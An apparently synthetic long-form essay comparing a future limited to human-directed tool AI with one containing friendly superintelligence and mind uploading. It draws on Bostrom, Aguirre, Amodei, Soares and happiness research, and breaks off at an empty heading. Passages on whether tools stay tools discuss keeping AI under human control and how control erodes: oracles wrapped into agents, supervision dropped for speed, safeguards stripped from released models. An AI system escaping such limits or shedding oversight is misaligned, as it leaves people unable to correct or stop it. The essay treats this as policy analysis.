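# Human flourishing in technologically advanced societies with and without superintelligence

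## The two futures and what separates them

Philosophers and futurists describe two good long-term futures for humanity. In the first, people live much as they always have, but medicine has dealt with most disease, nobody is poor, and machines do the dull work under human direction. In the second, friendly minds far more intelligent than any human's have remade the world, and people can leave their bodies behind if they wish. This second future is associated with the singularity, the transition in which intelligence improves itself far past the human level and remakes society. Which future would be better for the people in it depends on what each contains, so this section defines its terms first.

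Superintelligence means an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A program that outperforms every human only in a single field, such as chess or protein chemistry, does not count.

Mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail that a computer can run the mind. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes three steps. First, technicians slice preserved brain tissue and scan it with an array of microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the resulting model. If the procedure worked, the mind would exist as software, including its memory and personality, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world.

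The classic argument for a singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Bostrom adds that the easiest improvements come first, so growth accelerates only if intelligence rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

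A civilisation is technologically mature when it has nearly all physically attainable capabilities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom measures this maturity by economic productivity and control over nature, and expects that a mature civilisation could build uploads and superintelligent minds.

The bounded society has advanced medicine, abundance and tool AI, which is powerful but limited in autonomy or scope and works under human direction. It lacks superintelligence and uploaded minds. The post-singularity society has superintelligence that is friendly to people, and it offers mind uploading. Neither society is poor or sickly, so the usual argument for progress, that it ends hunger and cures cancer, gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

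### Four combinations

Descriptions of the singularity tend to bundle superintelligence with uploading, but a society could have one and not the other.

The bounded society is one with neither. The thread *Absent Transhumanism and Transformative Technologies, Which Utopia is Left?* invited readers of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and the future of AI, to design such a society.

Uploading without superintelligence gives something like the society of emulated minds that the economist Robin Hanson has described, but a civilisation might not be able to stay at that stage. Copying an upload would take as long as copying a large piece of software, perhaps minutes or hours, and Bostrom thinks uploads might run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. This would create an enormous supply of skilled researchers, some of whom would presumably work on better minds. Bostrom considers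 an intelligence explosion realistic from such numbers alone. A society that wanted uploads but not superintelligence would therefore have to restrain its uploads.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), describes a future with superintelligence but without uploading. In the base case, Bostrom supposes that superintelligence delivers rejuvenation medicine, which lowers people's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old and keeps it there, while they remain biological. He mentions uploading only as a more radical possibility, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

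The fourth society has both. The philosopher David Chalmers described four possible outcomes for people after a singularity in a 2010 paper, summarised in the LessWrong post *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration with them. Integration would require people to become superintelligent themselves, and one way to do that is uploading. Chalmers preferred gradual uploading, followed by enhancement.

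The first and fourth societies differ in both superintelligence and uploading, but an argument about the pair may concern only one of these differences. On Bostrom's assumptions, very long life requires superintelligence but not uploading. The worry that human effort becomes pointless beside greater minds is also about superintelligence, and someone who holds it could still welcome a backup copy of themselves. Doubts about whether an upload is the same person as the original do not apply to the third society, which has no uploading.

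People also don't all have to live in the same kind of society. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, the futurist Anders Sandberg imagines a trade in which people who prefer a modest life keep Earth as an idyllic place for gardening, while the expansionists go elsewhere. Earth would resemble a bounded society to the people living there, but its survival would depend on neighbours who hadn't accepted the same bounds.

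### Why a society might lack superintelligence

A society may lack superintelligence because it is impossible to build, because people have given it up for good, or because they have postponed it. Daily life could be exactly the same in all three cases.

A radical change in the human condition is hard to rule out. Bostrom finds nothing in physics that forbids one, and he argues that difficulty alone would not prevent it if the work divides into steps that are each feasible. The difficulty would have to be of a special kind, such as systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. It would also have to block every route, biological as well as digital. His technological completion conjecture holds more generally that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every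 important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, though he does not claim that this must be true. Chalmers reached a similar view of the singularity, expecting the main obstacles to be ones of motivation rather than capacity.

A decision to give up superintelligence would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory, and on Bostrom's account it would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond. It would also have to be enforced without mind control, worldwide surveillance or other means that would themselves transform the human condition. A commenter under the *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* post raised the same difficulty for keeping a region isolated from AI, arguing that once humanity has created AI, it is an AI-creating species, and any region meant to stay free of AI needs some constraint that stops its inhabitants from making it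 again.

Postponing superintelligence is a smaller commitment than giving it up, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet, as Bostrom reads them, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Nobody could tell from the text of such a treaty whether superintelligence was being postponed or given up.

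How we judge the bounded society can depend on why it is bounded. If superintelligence and uploading are impossible, the society may already have reached technological maturity. It has given up nothing, nobody has to enforce the limit, and comparing it with the post-singularity society means comparing it with something that was never possible.

If people have given up superintelligence, the same society is in what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. He classes this with extinction as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. But the label doesn't establish that stagnation would be bad, because he defines stagnation by purely descriptive criteria and allows that an existential catastrophe might be beneficial, for instance if it prevented a worse one. Judging whether it would be bad requires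 an argument about value. The burdens of enforcing the limit also need justification, since they fall on people who never agreed to it.

How bad a postponement is depends heavily on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of people who might come to exist, a delay does little harm. Bostrom calls even several million years brief in the context of a cosmic future. On the person-affecting view, which counts only what an outcome does for particular people, usually those alive now, a delay that outlasts them is as bad as a permanent ban. Someone with a century left to live would be inconvenienced by a twenty-year delay but would die before a three-hundred-year delay ended.

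Daily life is by assumption identical in all three cases, so someone who judges a society only by how its members' daily lives feel should judge all three the same. Anyone who judges them differently also values something else, perhaps an open future, or who set the limit and why.

### The better outcome and the better gamble

Which society is better to live in is a separate question from what people should attempt now, and the answers can differ because the attempt is a gamble. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient on the operating table, while going without it carries a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The patient would be better off cured, but whether to operate, and whether to do so now or wait for a more skilful surgeon, depends on the odds.

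A little notation helps. Let *B* be the value of the bounded society, *P* the value of the post-singularity society, *F* the value of a failed attempt to reach it, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The post-singularity society is the better outcome if *P* > *B*. The attempt is the better gamble, for someone who goes by expected value, if

*pP* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

Suppose failure is worth nothing and *P* is twice *B*. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in two. If *P* is ten times *B*, a chance above one in ten is enough. So a person can think the post-singularity society would be far better and still consistently oppose trying for it. Someone who prefers the bounded society as an outcome has no reason to try for the other, unless the bounded society is itself hard to reach.

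The inequality treats *B* as certain, but a world that forgoes superintelligence might never cure most disease or end poverty. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day on the path without superintelligence, and that this path also includes other dangerous technologies. A fair comparison would account for the uncertainty on both sides and consider launching later as well as launching now or never. Even so, his calculations answer only part of the question. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out the impersonal view, and with it factors that would matter for deciding what is best all things considered.

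### What people propose when the singularity is off the table

The LessWrong thread, posted by July 2014, was an early attempt to get people to think about the bounded society for its own sake. Its premise was that science can never change human nature and that artificial general intelligence, nanotechnology and biological immortality are impossible. Readers were to redesign the Earth within those limits and could change anything from architecture and money to the constitution and the ratio of the sexes. They were warned that arrangements too far from what evolved brains can accept might revert or end in catastrophe. Readers who did not weigh everyone's values equally were to design for their own. The opening post expressed a suspicion that people on the forum, unlike most people, seldom thought about improvements that need no transformative technology.

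The most detailed reply divides the planet into ecological regions, each with its own cuisine and farming, and connects them by high-speed rail. Highly automated businesses make the necessities, and everyone receives a basic income and free medical care. One currency buys necessities and most manufactured goods, and another buys luxuries and bespoke work. A poet might occasionally earn a few "human-dollars" while machines provide everyone's food. Work is no longer tied to employment, and people who do not fit in can leave.

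Another proposal relies entirely on the right to leave. A planetary government would run the railways and enforce only that right on city-states that otherwise govern themselves. Other participants asked what would stop a government with overwhelming military power from taking more, and the proposer answered that the city-states would supply its forces. Later in the discussion, someone proposes dismantling the Earth to build a fleet of habitats and grouping people by whom they can tolerate living with.

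These comments come from pseudonymous volunteers, and one participant objected that asking for replies without first deciding what they would show proves little. The thread is almost no evidence of what people in general want, but it is more useful for showing where the constraints failed. One reader noticed that the rules permit very good brain scanners and supercomputers, from which uploads would follow with some "fairly mundane tinkering". Another suggested research into better education, expert systems and the strongest possible non-general AI, and was told that this would cause a kind of intelligence explosion quite soon, so the exercise should freeze technical progress altogether. Progress within the limits kept leading to the edge of them, so a bounded society that continues to do science will need a reason for stopping where it does.

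One participant complained that every utopia without technological advance felt like stagnation. The reply was that nobody had said these societies must stay static, and that people can design a society to cope with unplanned change.

A harsher commenter declared human life on Earth "boring/pointless without the Singularity". He had once asked a friend to describe his utopia and was horrified to hear about better care for nature and a lot of Slovenian culture. One person replied that doubling the human lifespan would surely be better than nothing, and that open questions such as the Riemann hypothesis would stay interesting either way. He or she also compared the commenter's attitude to the religious conviction that everything is meaningless without one's own faith. A more sympathetic reader suggested a milder interpretation, that even the best futures without the transforming technologies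 are orders of magnitude less appealing. Somebody else remarked that life could be just as pointless with a singularity, since most human values lose their meaning if one takes a broad enough view.

The milder reading is the one worth arguing about. A future can be worth having even if another would be a thousand times better, just as a decent wage is not poverty because someone else has a fortune. Calling the lesser future pointless requires a separate premise about how good a future must be to be worth having. Another participant offered one, arguing that without a singularity suffering would outweigh everything good by many orders of magnitude, and that ending all life would be preferable. But he argued largely from the suffering in the world as it is, and his critics pointed out that the exercise concerned a repaired world, in which much of that suffering could be gone.

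A later poster on the same forum asked for any good future, over a billion years or more, that does not involve a friendly superintelligence. "Good" meant a future the respondent would personally prefer to be in or, more weakly, would not want erased. Respondents also had to explain what would stop somebody from building a hostile superintelligence and what would keep competition from destroying everything of value. One answer was simply no. In another, a group of exceptionally intelligent or enhanced humans would set up a stable world government, which would then turn to uploading and gradually raise the uploads' intelligence. A third expected society to continue much as it is, with people extending their own minds and no single party in control. Both hopeful answers remove a limit that defines the bounded society. They fit Bostrom's view that the longer the timescale, the less likely a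 civilisation is to stay within a narrow band of development. Staying within that band for a century or a millennium is much more plausible.

### A pair of societies to compare

Arguments about futures this general slip easily from one set of facts to another. It helps to fix two societies by stipulation.

| | Bounded society | Post-singularity society |
|---|---|---|
| Life ahead, on average | 110 healthy years | about 1,400 years, or life as an upload |
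| Human work | a little | none needed |
| Artificial minds | AI tools that people direct | minds far greater than any human's, friendly to people |
| Uploading | none | available |
| Population | ten billion | left open, since uploads can be copied |

These figures are assumptions rather than forecasts. Nobody has shown that medicine without superintelligence could give people another 110 healthy years, or that superintelligence would give them 1,400. The 1,400-year figure comes from Bostrom's working paper. The 110-year figure is well above today's average remaining life, which he puts at roughly 40 years. He puts the median age of the world's population at a little over 30, so a person of that age in the bounded society would live past 140. In the LessWrong thread, one participant thought the rules allowed a lifespan of 150 years, while another doubted that an unmodified human body could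 last that long.

Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture, where people live at leisure among vast machine minds, gives a fair idea of the society in the right-hand column. The left-hand column has no such familiar model, and its figures are deliberately generous because a bounded society in which people died at 80 and worked long hours would lose the comparison too easily. Everyone in the bounded society can instead expect 110 good years. The other society still offers nearly thirteen times as many, but its advocates have to explain what the extra years and the greater minds would add to lives that already lack very little.

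## What can be achieved without superintelligence

Advocates of superintelligence often say that it would cure diseases, end poverty and supply clean energy. Even if they are right, human researchers with good tools might achieve the same things without it, only later. People can die because of the delay, but a society is still better off getting these benefits late than never getting them.

### Tool AI

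The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can get almost everything they want from AI without superintelligence. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a machine that can do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level. He describes it as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks this combination makes people effective and would also allow machines to replace them entirely.

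If engineers leave out generality, autonomy or high intelligence, they get a tool. Without generality, they get a program like AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. Without autonomy, they get an oracle, which answers difficult questions on many subjects but takes no action. Without high intelligence, they would get something like a capable assistant, which is general and autonomous but no smarter than a competent person. Aguirre also wants engineers to combine such tools into larger systems that people can monitor, with no single tool coming close to AGI.

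Aguirre doesn't consider a system safe just because it lacks one property. He argues that people must make the important decisions themselves and that, wherever a system acts alone, its makers should state and justify the probability that it will exceed its limits. Ideally they would prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always switch the system off. When he wrote, such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

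The bounded society must limit oracles more strictly than Aguirre does, because an oracle far smarter than any human in practically every field would be a superintelligence even if it never acted on its own. The society can have programs that are superhuman in single fields, but its oracles must stay well short of superintelligence.

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the Tool AI scenario, developers concentrate on powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people and deliver many of the benefits usually expected from AGI. In the d/acc scenario, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, progress is bottom-up. Advances in science, government and infrastructure come from technologies that help people coordinate, and developers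 prioritise defensive technologies.

Tool AI is about what machines may do, while d/acc is more about who builds and controls them. A society could adopt both, although they conflict over the release of powerful models. Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers may release publicly, because users can remove a model's safeguards. A decentralised society would find such limits harder to enforce.

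Petrini and Erkers drew on expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, and designed each scenario to be plausible under specific conditions. In *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism rather than predictions or endorsements. The scenarios make the bounded society easier to picture, but they are not evidence that tools would deliver the promised benefits.

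### Disease

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more capable AI than Aguirre thinks people need. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks, and millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. This goes beyond tool AI, and Aguirre uses a similar description to illustrate the lower end of superintelligence. Yet Amodei rejects the idea that this AI would transform the world within days, because cells grow at a fixed speed, experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and a well-behaved AI would have to respect the law and people's wishes.

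His central prediction is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most genetic and mental illness. Human biologists would make the same progress without powerful AI, so if he is right about the rate, the bounded society would also get most of these cures, several decades later.

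Without superintelligence, eliminating most cancer might take many decades. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, and concludes that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. If that rate continued, the death rate after 75 years would be about 22% of today's (0.98<sup>75</sup>), which is consistent with his conclusion. But the 95% reduction he considers possible with powerful AI would take almost 150 years. Actual progress won't be this steady, because the remaining cancers may be the hardest to treat and better tools may speed up research.

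Amodei argues that biology is short of insight as well as data. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

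This is good evidence that more insight would help, but the insight need not come from an autonomous machine. Aguirre argues that millions of talented people already work on such problems and would make enormous gains with better tools. He accepts that curing every disease would take longer this way and that the delay is a real drawback.

The size of the delay depends partly on how researchers spend their time. Suppose thinking takes up a share *s* of a project and machines make the thinking *k* times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

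1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If thinking takes up 40% of the time in a cell biology project, tools that double its speed make the project 1.25 times as fast. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster makes it only about 1.7 times as fast, because the cells still need time to grow. On a single project, superintelligence therefore has a modest advantage over such tools. It gains far more by choosing better experiments and by running many projects at once. Amodei thinks many of the important discoveries don't depend on one another, so a million autonomous researchers could pursue them in parallel. Tools that work under human direction can't be scaled up in the same way, because each project needs a person to direct it.

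Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes a position closer to Aguirre's. Despite its title, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes tools that mostly specialise in one field and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He claims this approach could bring almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks.

Suleyman's main example is a Microsoft system that diagnoses difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account, it diagnosed 85% correctly, while human doctors reach at most about 20% and order more expensive tests. These are the company's own figures, and the cases are puzzles with known answers. The results support the idea that a tool can spread expert diagnosis to places without experts, but they don't show whether a tool could find a treatment that no expert knows.

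### Ageing

Amodei thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. The comparison is weak because most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, whereas another doubling would require medicine to slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but thinks a change of this size has a precedent.

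Amodei's biological evidence is more relevant. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. If the drugs worked as well in humans, a 75-year life would last roughly 94 to 112 years. A 30-year-old in the bounded society would live another 110 years, to 140, so its doctors would need considerably better treatments than these drugs. This evidence doesn't indicate that only a superintelligence could find them. Amodei estimates that human scientists might do so in about a century.

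Medical advances that take a century would come too late for nearly everyone alive now. People alive today could live for many centuries only if medicine reached what Amodei calls escape velocity, where new treatments extend people's lives long enough for them to benefit from the next ones. He hopes that powerful AI could bring this about for most of them, but says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible. The case for needing superintelligence is stronger here than for any other medical advance, because people alive now may not live long enough to benefit from slower progress.

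### Poverty and energy

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, since corruption, weak institutions and distrust are harder to solve with intelligence alone. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person within 5 to 10 years. He attributes half of this growth to better economic decisions made with AI and half to the spread of new technology.

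Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. In Amodei's dream scenario, it would grow by 20% a year with superintelligence and reach about $12,400 after ten years. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century under human planners. At that rate, income per person would reach $12,400 in about 19 years. So even in Amodei's scenario, superintelligence would save about nine years compared with the best that human governments have done. However, most poor countries haven't matched East Asia's growth, and their governments could ignore an AI's advice too.

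The economist Michael Webb, whom Aguirre quotes, thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. That is only his opinion, and growth doesn't end poverty unless poor people share in it. Aguirre expects even tool AI to displace huge numbers of workers over a period of years, so he wants some form of universal income or assets. A society with only tool AI can provide this, and a society with superintelligence would have to do something similar.

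Energy is an easier case. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI playing a large part, and expects AI to help make fusion work. He offers no calculation for either, but solar panels, wind turbines and batteries already exist, so cheap clean power requires improving and building them rather than superintelligence, though fusion is less certain.

Some people would accept more climate change now in order to build a superintelligence that would then repair the damage. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, rejects this plan on the grounds that we lack sufficient reason to think a superintelligence capable of solving such problems is close.

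### What recent discoveries indicate

AlphaFold is good evidence for Aguirre's view. Amodei notes that it solved important problems much better than humans had in decades of careful physics modelling, and Aguirre notes that it used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. People chose the problem and decided what to do with the results. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle for an AI that designs and directs experiments as a senior biologist does. But its success in predicting protein structures doesn't show whether biology needs such an AI, since the later work still happened in human laboratories.

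The limits of tools are easier to study in mathematics, because researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. In March 2025 Aguirre cited a reported score of 25% for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians. He notes that even excellent mathematicians would need substantial time to solve them, if they could solve them at all. Models also improved quickly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, going from near-random guessing to expert level by 2024.

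These results support both sides. A machine can be extraordinarily good at mathematics without surpassing people in practically every field, so the bounded society could have most of what such systems offer. But o3 is a general model, not a narrow program like AlphaFold, so it already combines two of Aguirre's three properties.

Such scores are also weak evidence of how well machines could do research alone. People wrote the FrontierMath problems and had answers to compare the machine's with. Research also requires choosing questions that will turn out to matter, which is a different skill. Results are harder to check in open research because nobody has an answer key, so if a society insists on human checking, its tools may produce results faster than people can verify them.

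### The case that superintelligence is necessary

Nate Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), which Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft, argues that giving up superintelligence for good would be a huge tragedy. But Soares supports a ban on advanced AI, and he thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. He therefore disagrees with Aguirre mostly about the distant future, and Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems once people know how to do it safely.

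Soares sets a very demanding standard, judging a future by how much of its potential value people realise across all the space they could ever reach. A "Strong Utopia" realises at least 95% of it. A "Weak Utopia" realises less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run flourishing, merely human civilisations. By this standard, a healthy, peaceful Earth could be a near-total loss, because most of the stars would go unused. Someone who judges a future only by how well people live can reject this standard, and with it most of the case that superintelligence is necessary.

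Soares also claims that human minds are badly suited to working out what the future should look like. People can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, and he thinks greater intelligence can make the difference between solving a problem quickly and never solving it, which is true of some problems. But he concedes that an enormous number of people could probably do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would do, if they collaborated well and were willing to go very slowly.

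Soares also believes that much of the best life lies beyond the human range. In his view, a limit on intelligence would rule out most possible kinds of mind, and with them a huge share of potential value. Of his premises, this one most strongly supports the claim that superintelligence is strictly necessary, since an unmodified human could never have an experience that requires a greater mind, however long they waited. It is also the hardest to assess, because nobody can describe those lives well enough to compare them with good human ones. Soares isn't confident that star-sized minds would be more interesting or have more fun than smaller ones.

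Soares's last premise is that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence, which he considers 80% likely. Such a humanity could not defend itself against a civilisation that had superintelligence. He bases his expectation of meeting aliens on when humans appeared. If life rarely evolves, humans should have appeared at a random point in cosmic history. If it evolves easily, expanding civilisations will eventually take all the available space, so new species can appear only early on. Humans do seem to have appeared early, which Soares takes as weak to moderate evidence that life evolves easily and that we will eventually meet aliens.

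For a humanity that never builds superintelligence and never loses to aliens, Soares gives odds of 10 to Strong Utopia, 50 to Weak Utopia and 13 to everything worse. He stresses that these numbers are rough guesses. They imply a 14% chance of Strong Utopia and an 82% chance of at least Weak Utopia. Even if every outcome below Strong Utopia is counted as worth nothing, the expected value is 0.14 × 0.95, or about 13% of the maximum, so friendly superintelligence could be at most about eight times better.

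Soares says that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude" worse. His figures come close to that only if we include the danger from aliens, which reduces the chance of Strong Utopia to about 3% and raises the possible advantage of superintelligence to around 35 times. Yet he expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away and imagines meeting them hundreds of millions of years from now. The danger is therefore a reason not to renounce superintelligence forever, but hardly any reason to build it this millennium.

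The 82% doesn't apply directly to the bounded society either. Soares rules out advanced AI and radical improvements to human intelligence, but not uploading, and his benchmark for Weak Utopia is a universe of civilisations running on computers. Biological humans would have to settle the stars in bodies that need air and food.

Although Soares advocates superintelligence, he expects humans of present intelligence to settle many stars eventually without it, provided that groups can always leave and try new ways of organising themselves. Otherwise, he sees a big chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state, such as a stable totalitarian regime.

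Dangers from within would threaten the bounded society much sooner than aliens would. Aguirre warns that a capable AI tool could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists. He thinks better safeguards may be enough where developers control access, but not where anyone can download and modify the model. The society would have to keep such risks low for as long as it lasted. If the chance of ruin were one in a thousand each year, the society would have only about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. A friendly superintelligence might watch for these dangers more reliably than people can, although Aguirre thinks trying to build one is more dangerous than the tools are.

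### Whether tools stay tools

Aguirre's three properties are harder to separate in practice than in theory. He admits that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that engineers may struggle to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Somebody can turn an oracle into an agent by connecting its answers to something that acts on them. Much of the autonomy in current systems comes from fairly simple software around the model, which lets it use other programs, check its own work and continue for many steps.

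People will often want to remove human supervision because it takes time, and a company without it can work faster than a competitor that keeps it. Aguirre estimates that the world's economic output is worth about $100 trillion a year, and a significant fraction of that could go to those who replace human labour. Suleyman likewise warns that less safe systems may develop faster than the limited ones he wants to build.

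A society could have a separate superhuman program for medicine, engineering, law and almost every other field without any of them being a superintelligence. But if somebody connected them so that they set each other's tasks and pursued shared goals, the whole might well be one. Aguirre accepts that a composite system could be highly general and highly capable, and relies on people to understand and direct the connections between its parts. The bounded society's limit would then have to cover how people connect their machines as well as how powerful each machine is.

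Aguirre suggests that developers could train systems that plan only a short way ahead, or build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. He also proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run models, and impose the heaviest liability on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He presents these limits as a way to gain time and control, and thinks humanity may later choose to build something more powerful. A society that intends to remain without superintelligence would have to maintain the limits long after the period his plan covers.

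The marks below assume it succeeds. "Slower without" means human researchers with tools could probably achieve the good, but perhaps too late for many people alive today.

| Good | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of most infectious disease | attainable without | People eradicated smallpox without AI, and vaccine technology keeps improving |
| An end to most cancer, genetic disease and Alzheimer's | slower without | Human science is making progress, but may need most of a century or longer |
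| Lives of about 140 years | slower without | No known law of biology forbids them, but existing drugs fall well short even in rats |
| Many centuries of life for people alive today | probably only with | Research would have to succeed before they die, if biology allows it at all |
| An end to poverty | attainable without | East Asian economies grew fast enough under human planners, and the main obstacles are political |
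| Cheap, clean energy | attainable without | The main technologies exist, though fusion may take longer |
| Scientific discovery in general | slower without | Tools need people to direct projects and check results |
| Protection from human-made catastrophe | slower without | People can reduce the risks, but must then keep them low indefinitely |
| Protection from a superintelligent alien civilisation | probably only with | Lesser minds would be unlikely to match its technology |
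| Settlement of other stars | slower without | Soares expects present-day human intelligence to be enough, given time and the freedom to leave |
| Experiences that require a greater mind than any human's | probably only with | Patience and better tools can't give them to an unmodified human |

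## Wellbeing in the two societies

Whether anything could improve a healthy and prosperous life depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into the three groups Derek Parfit used in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, where pleasure is any experience that feels good, from taking a hot bath to following a proof. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, even if they feel nothing when they get it. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither enjoy them nor want them.

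Suppose a woman is happy because she believes her husband loves her, but he is indifferent and she never finds out. A hedonist thinks she has lost nothing. A desire theorist thinks she has lost something, because she wanted him to love her and he doesn't. A list theorist agrees if love is on the list, whether or not she wanted it.

If a year is worth *b* in the bounded society and *p* in the post-singularity society, the two lives are worth 110*b* and 1,400*p*. The shorter life is worth more only if its years are nearly thirteen times as good. That is hard to believe when both societies are comfortable, so anyone who simply adds up the value of the years will choose the longer life. Whether very long lives keep their value is a separate question. It is less obvious which society has the better years, and the three theories disagree about it.

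### What abundance does for mood

Both societies are rich, so the first question is how wealth affects people's wellbeing now. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional wellbeing rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data to resolve the conflict. The data were about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones asked them, typically three times a day, how they felt at that moment on a scale from very bad to very good.

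Average happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. Among the least happy 15% of people, however, it leveled off at an income of about $100,000. Among the happiest, it rose faster above that income than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people with good incomes gave the happiest possible answers. Such questions can identify unhappy people without distinguishing the happy from the very happy.

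Income has a small effect on happiness. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That is about four doublings of income, at a little over one point per doubling. If the pattern continued, another five points would take an income of more than $4 million. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. A hedonist should therefore expect more from the bounded society's medicine than from its wealth. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the remaining misery at high incomes may come from heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Abundance wouldn't cure any of these, though better treatment might cure depression.

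Later work supports the overall rise more than the flattening among the unhappy. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, the psychologist Ruben Arslan (2024) points out that the $100,000 threshold came from the earlier study and was not estimated from the new data. The analysis also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, which doesn't fit the explanation. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, algorithms that could fit a curve of any shape to German, British and Gallup survey data also followed the logarithmic pattern. Killingsworth's own *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared a large American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found the wealthy substantially happier. He published that paper himself, and it had not been peer reviewed, according to Xataka On's report on the study.

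None of these results can show how happy people would be in either society, because they compare richer and poorer people at one time and don't measure the effect of raising everyone's income. The economist Richard Easterlin observed that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite substantial economic growth. One explanation, which *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes, is that people judge their own position against other people's, so growth that raises everyone's income may leave them no more satisfied. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) found that people with little money can also be very satisfied. Neither finding contradicts Killingsworth's, because life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole and need not rise and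 fall with mood.

Studies of lottery winners come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets the money. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald compared 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average with people who had won little or nothing. The big winners suffered more mental stress in the year of the win but were slightly better off psychologically after two years. But lottery winners get rich while their neighbours don't, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when a whole society grows rich.

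Money would also buy different things in the two societies. Part of its effect on wellbeing today presumably comes from protection against illness, debt and bad jobs, most of which the bounded society has already dealt with. Killingsworth's scale is also limited because it runs from "very bad" to "very good" as people now understand those words. If superintelligence made new kinds of experience possible, extending his line would not show how good they were.

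### Raising the floor and the ceiling of mood

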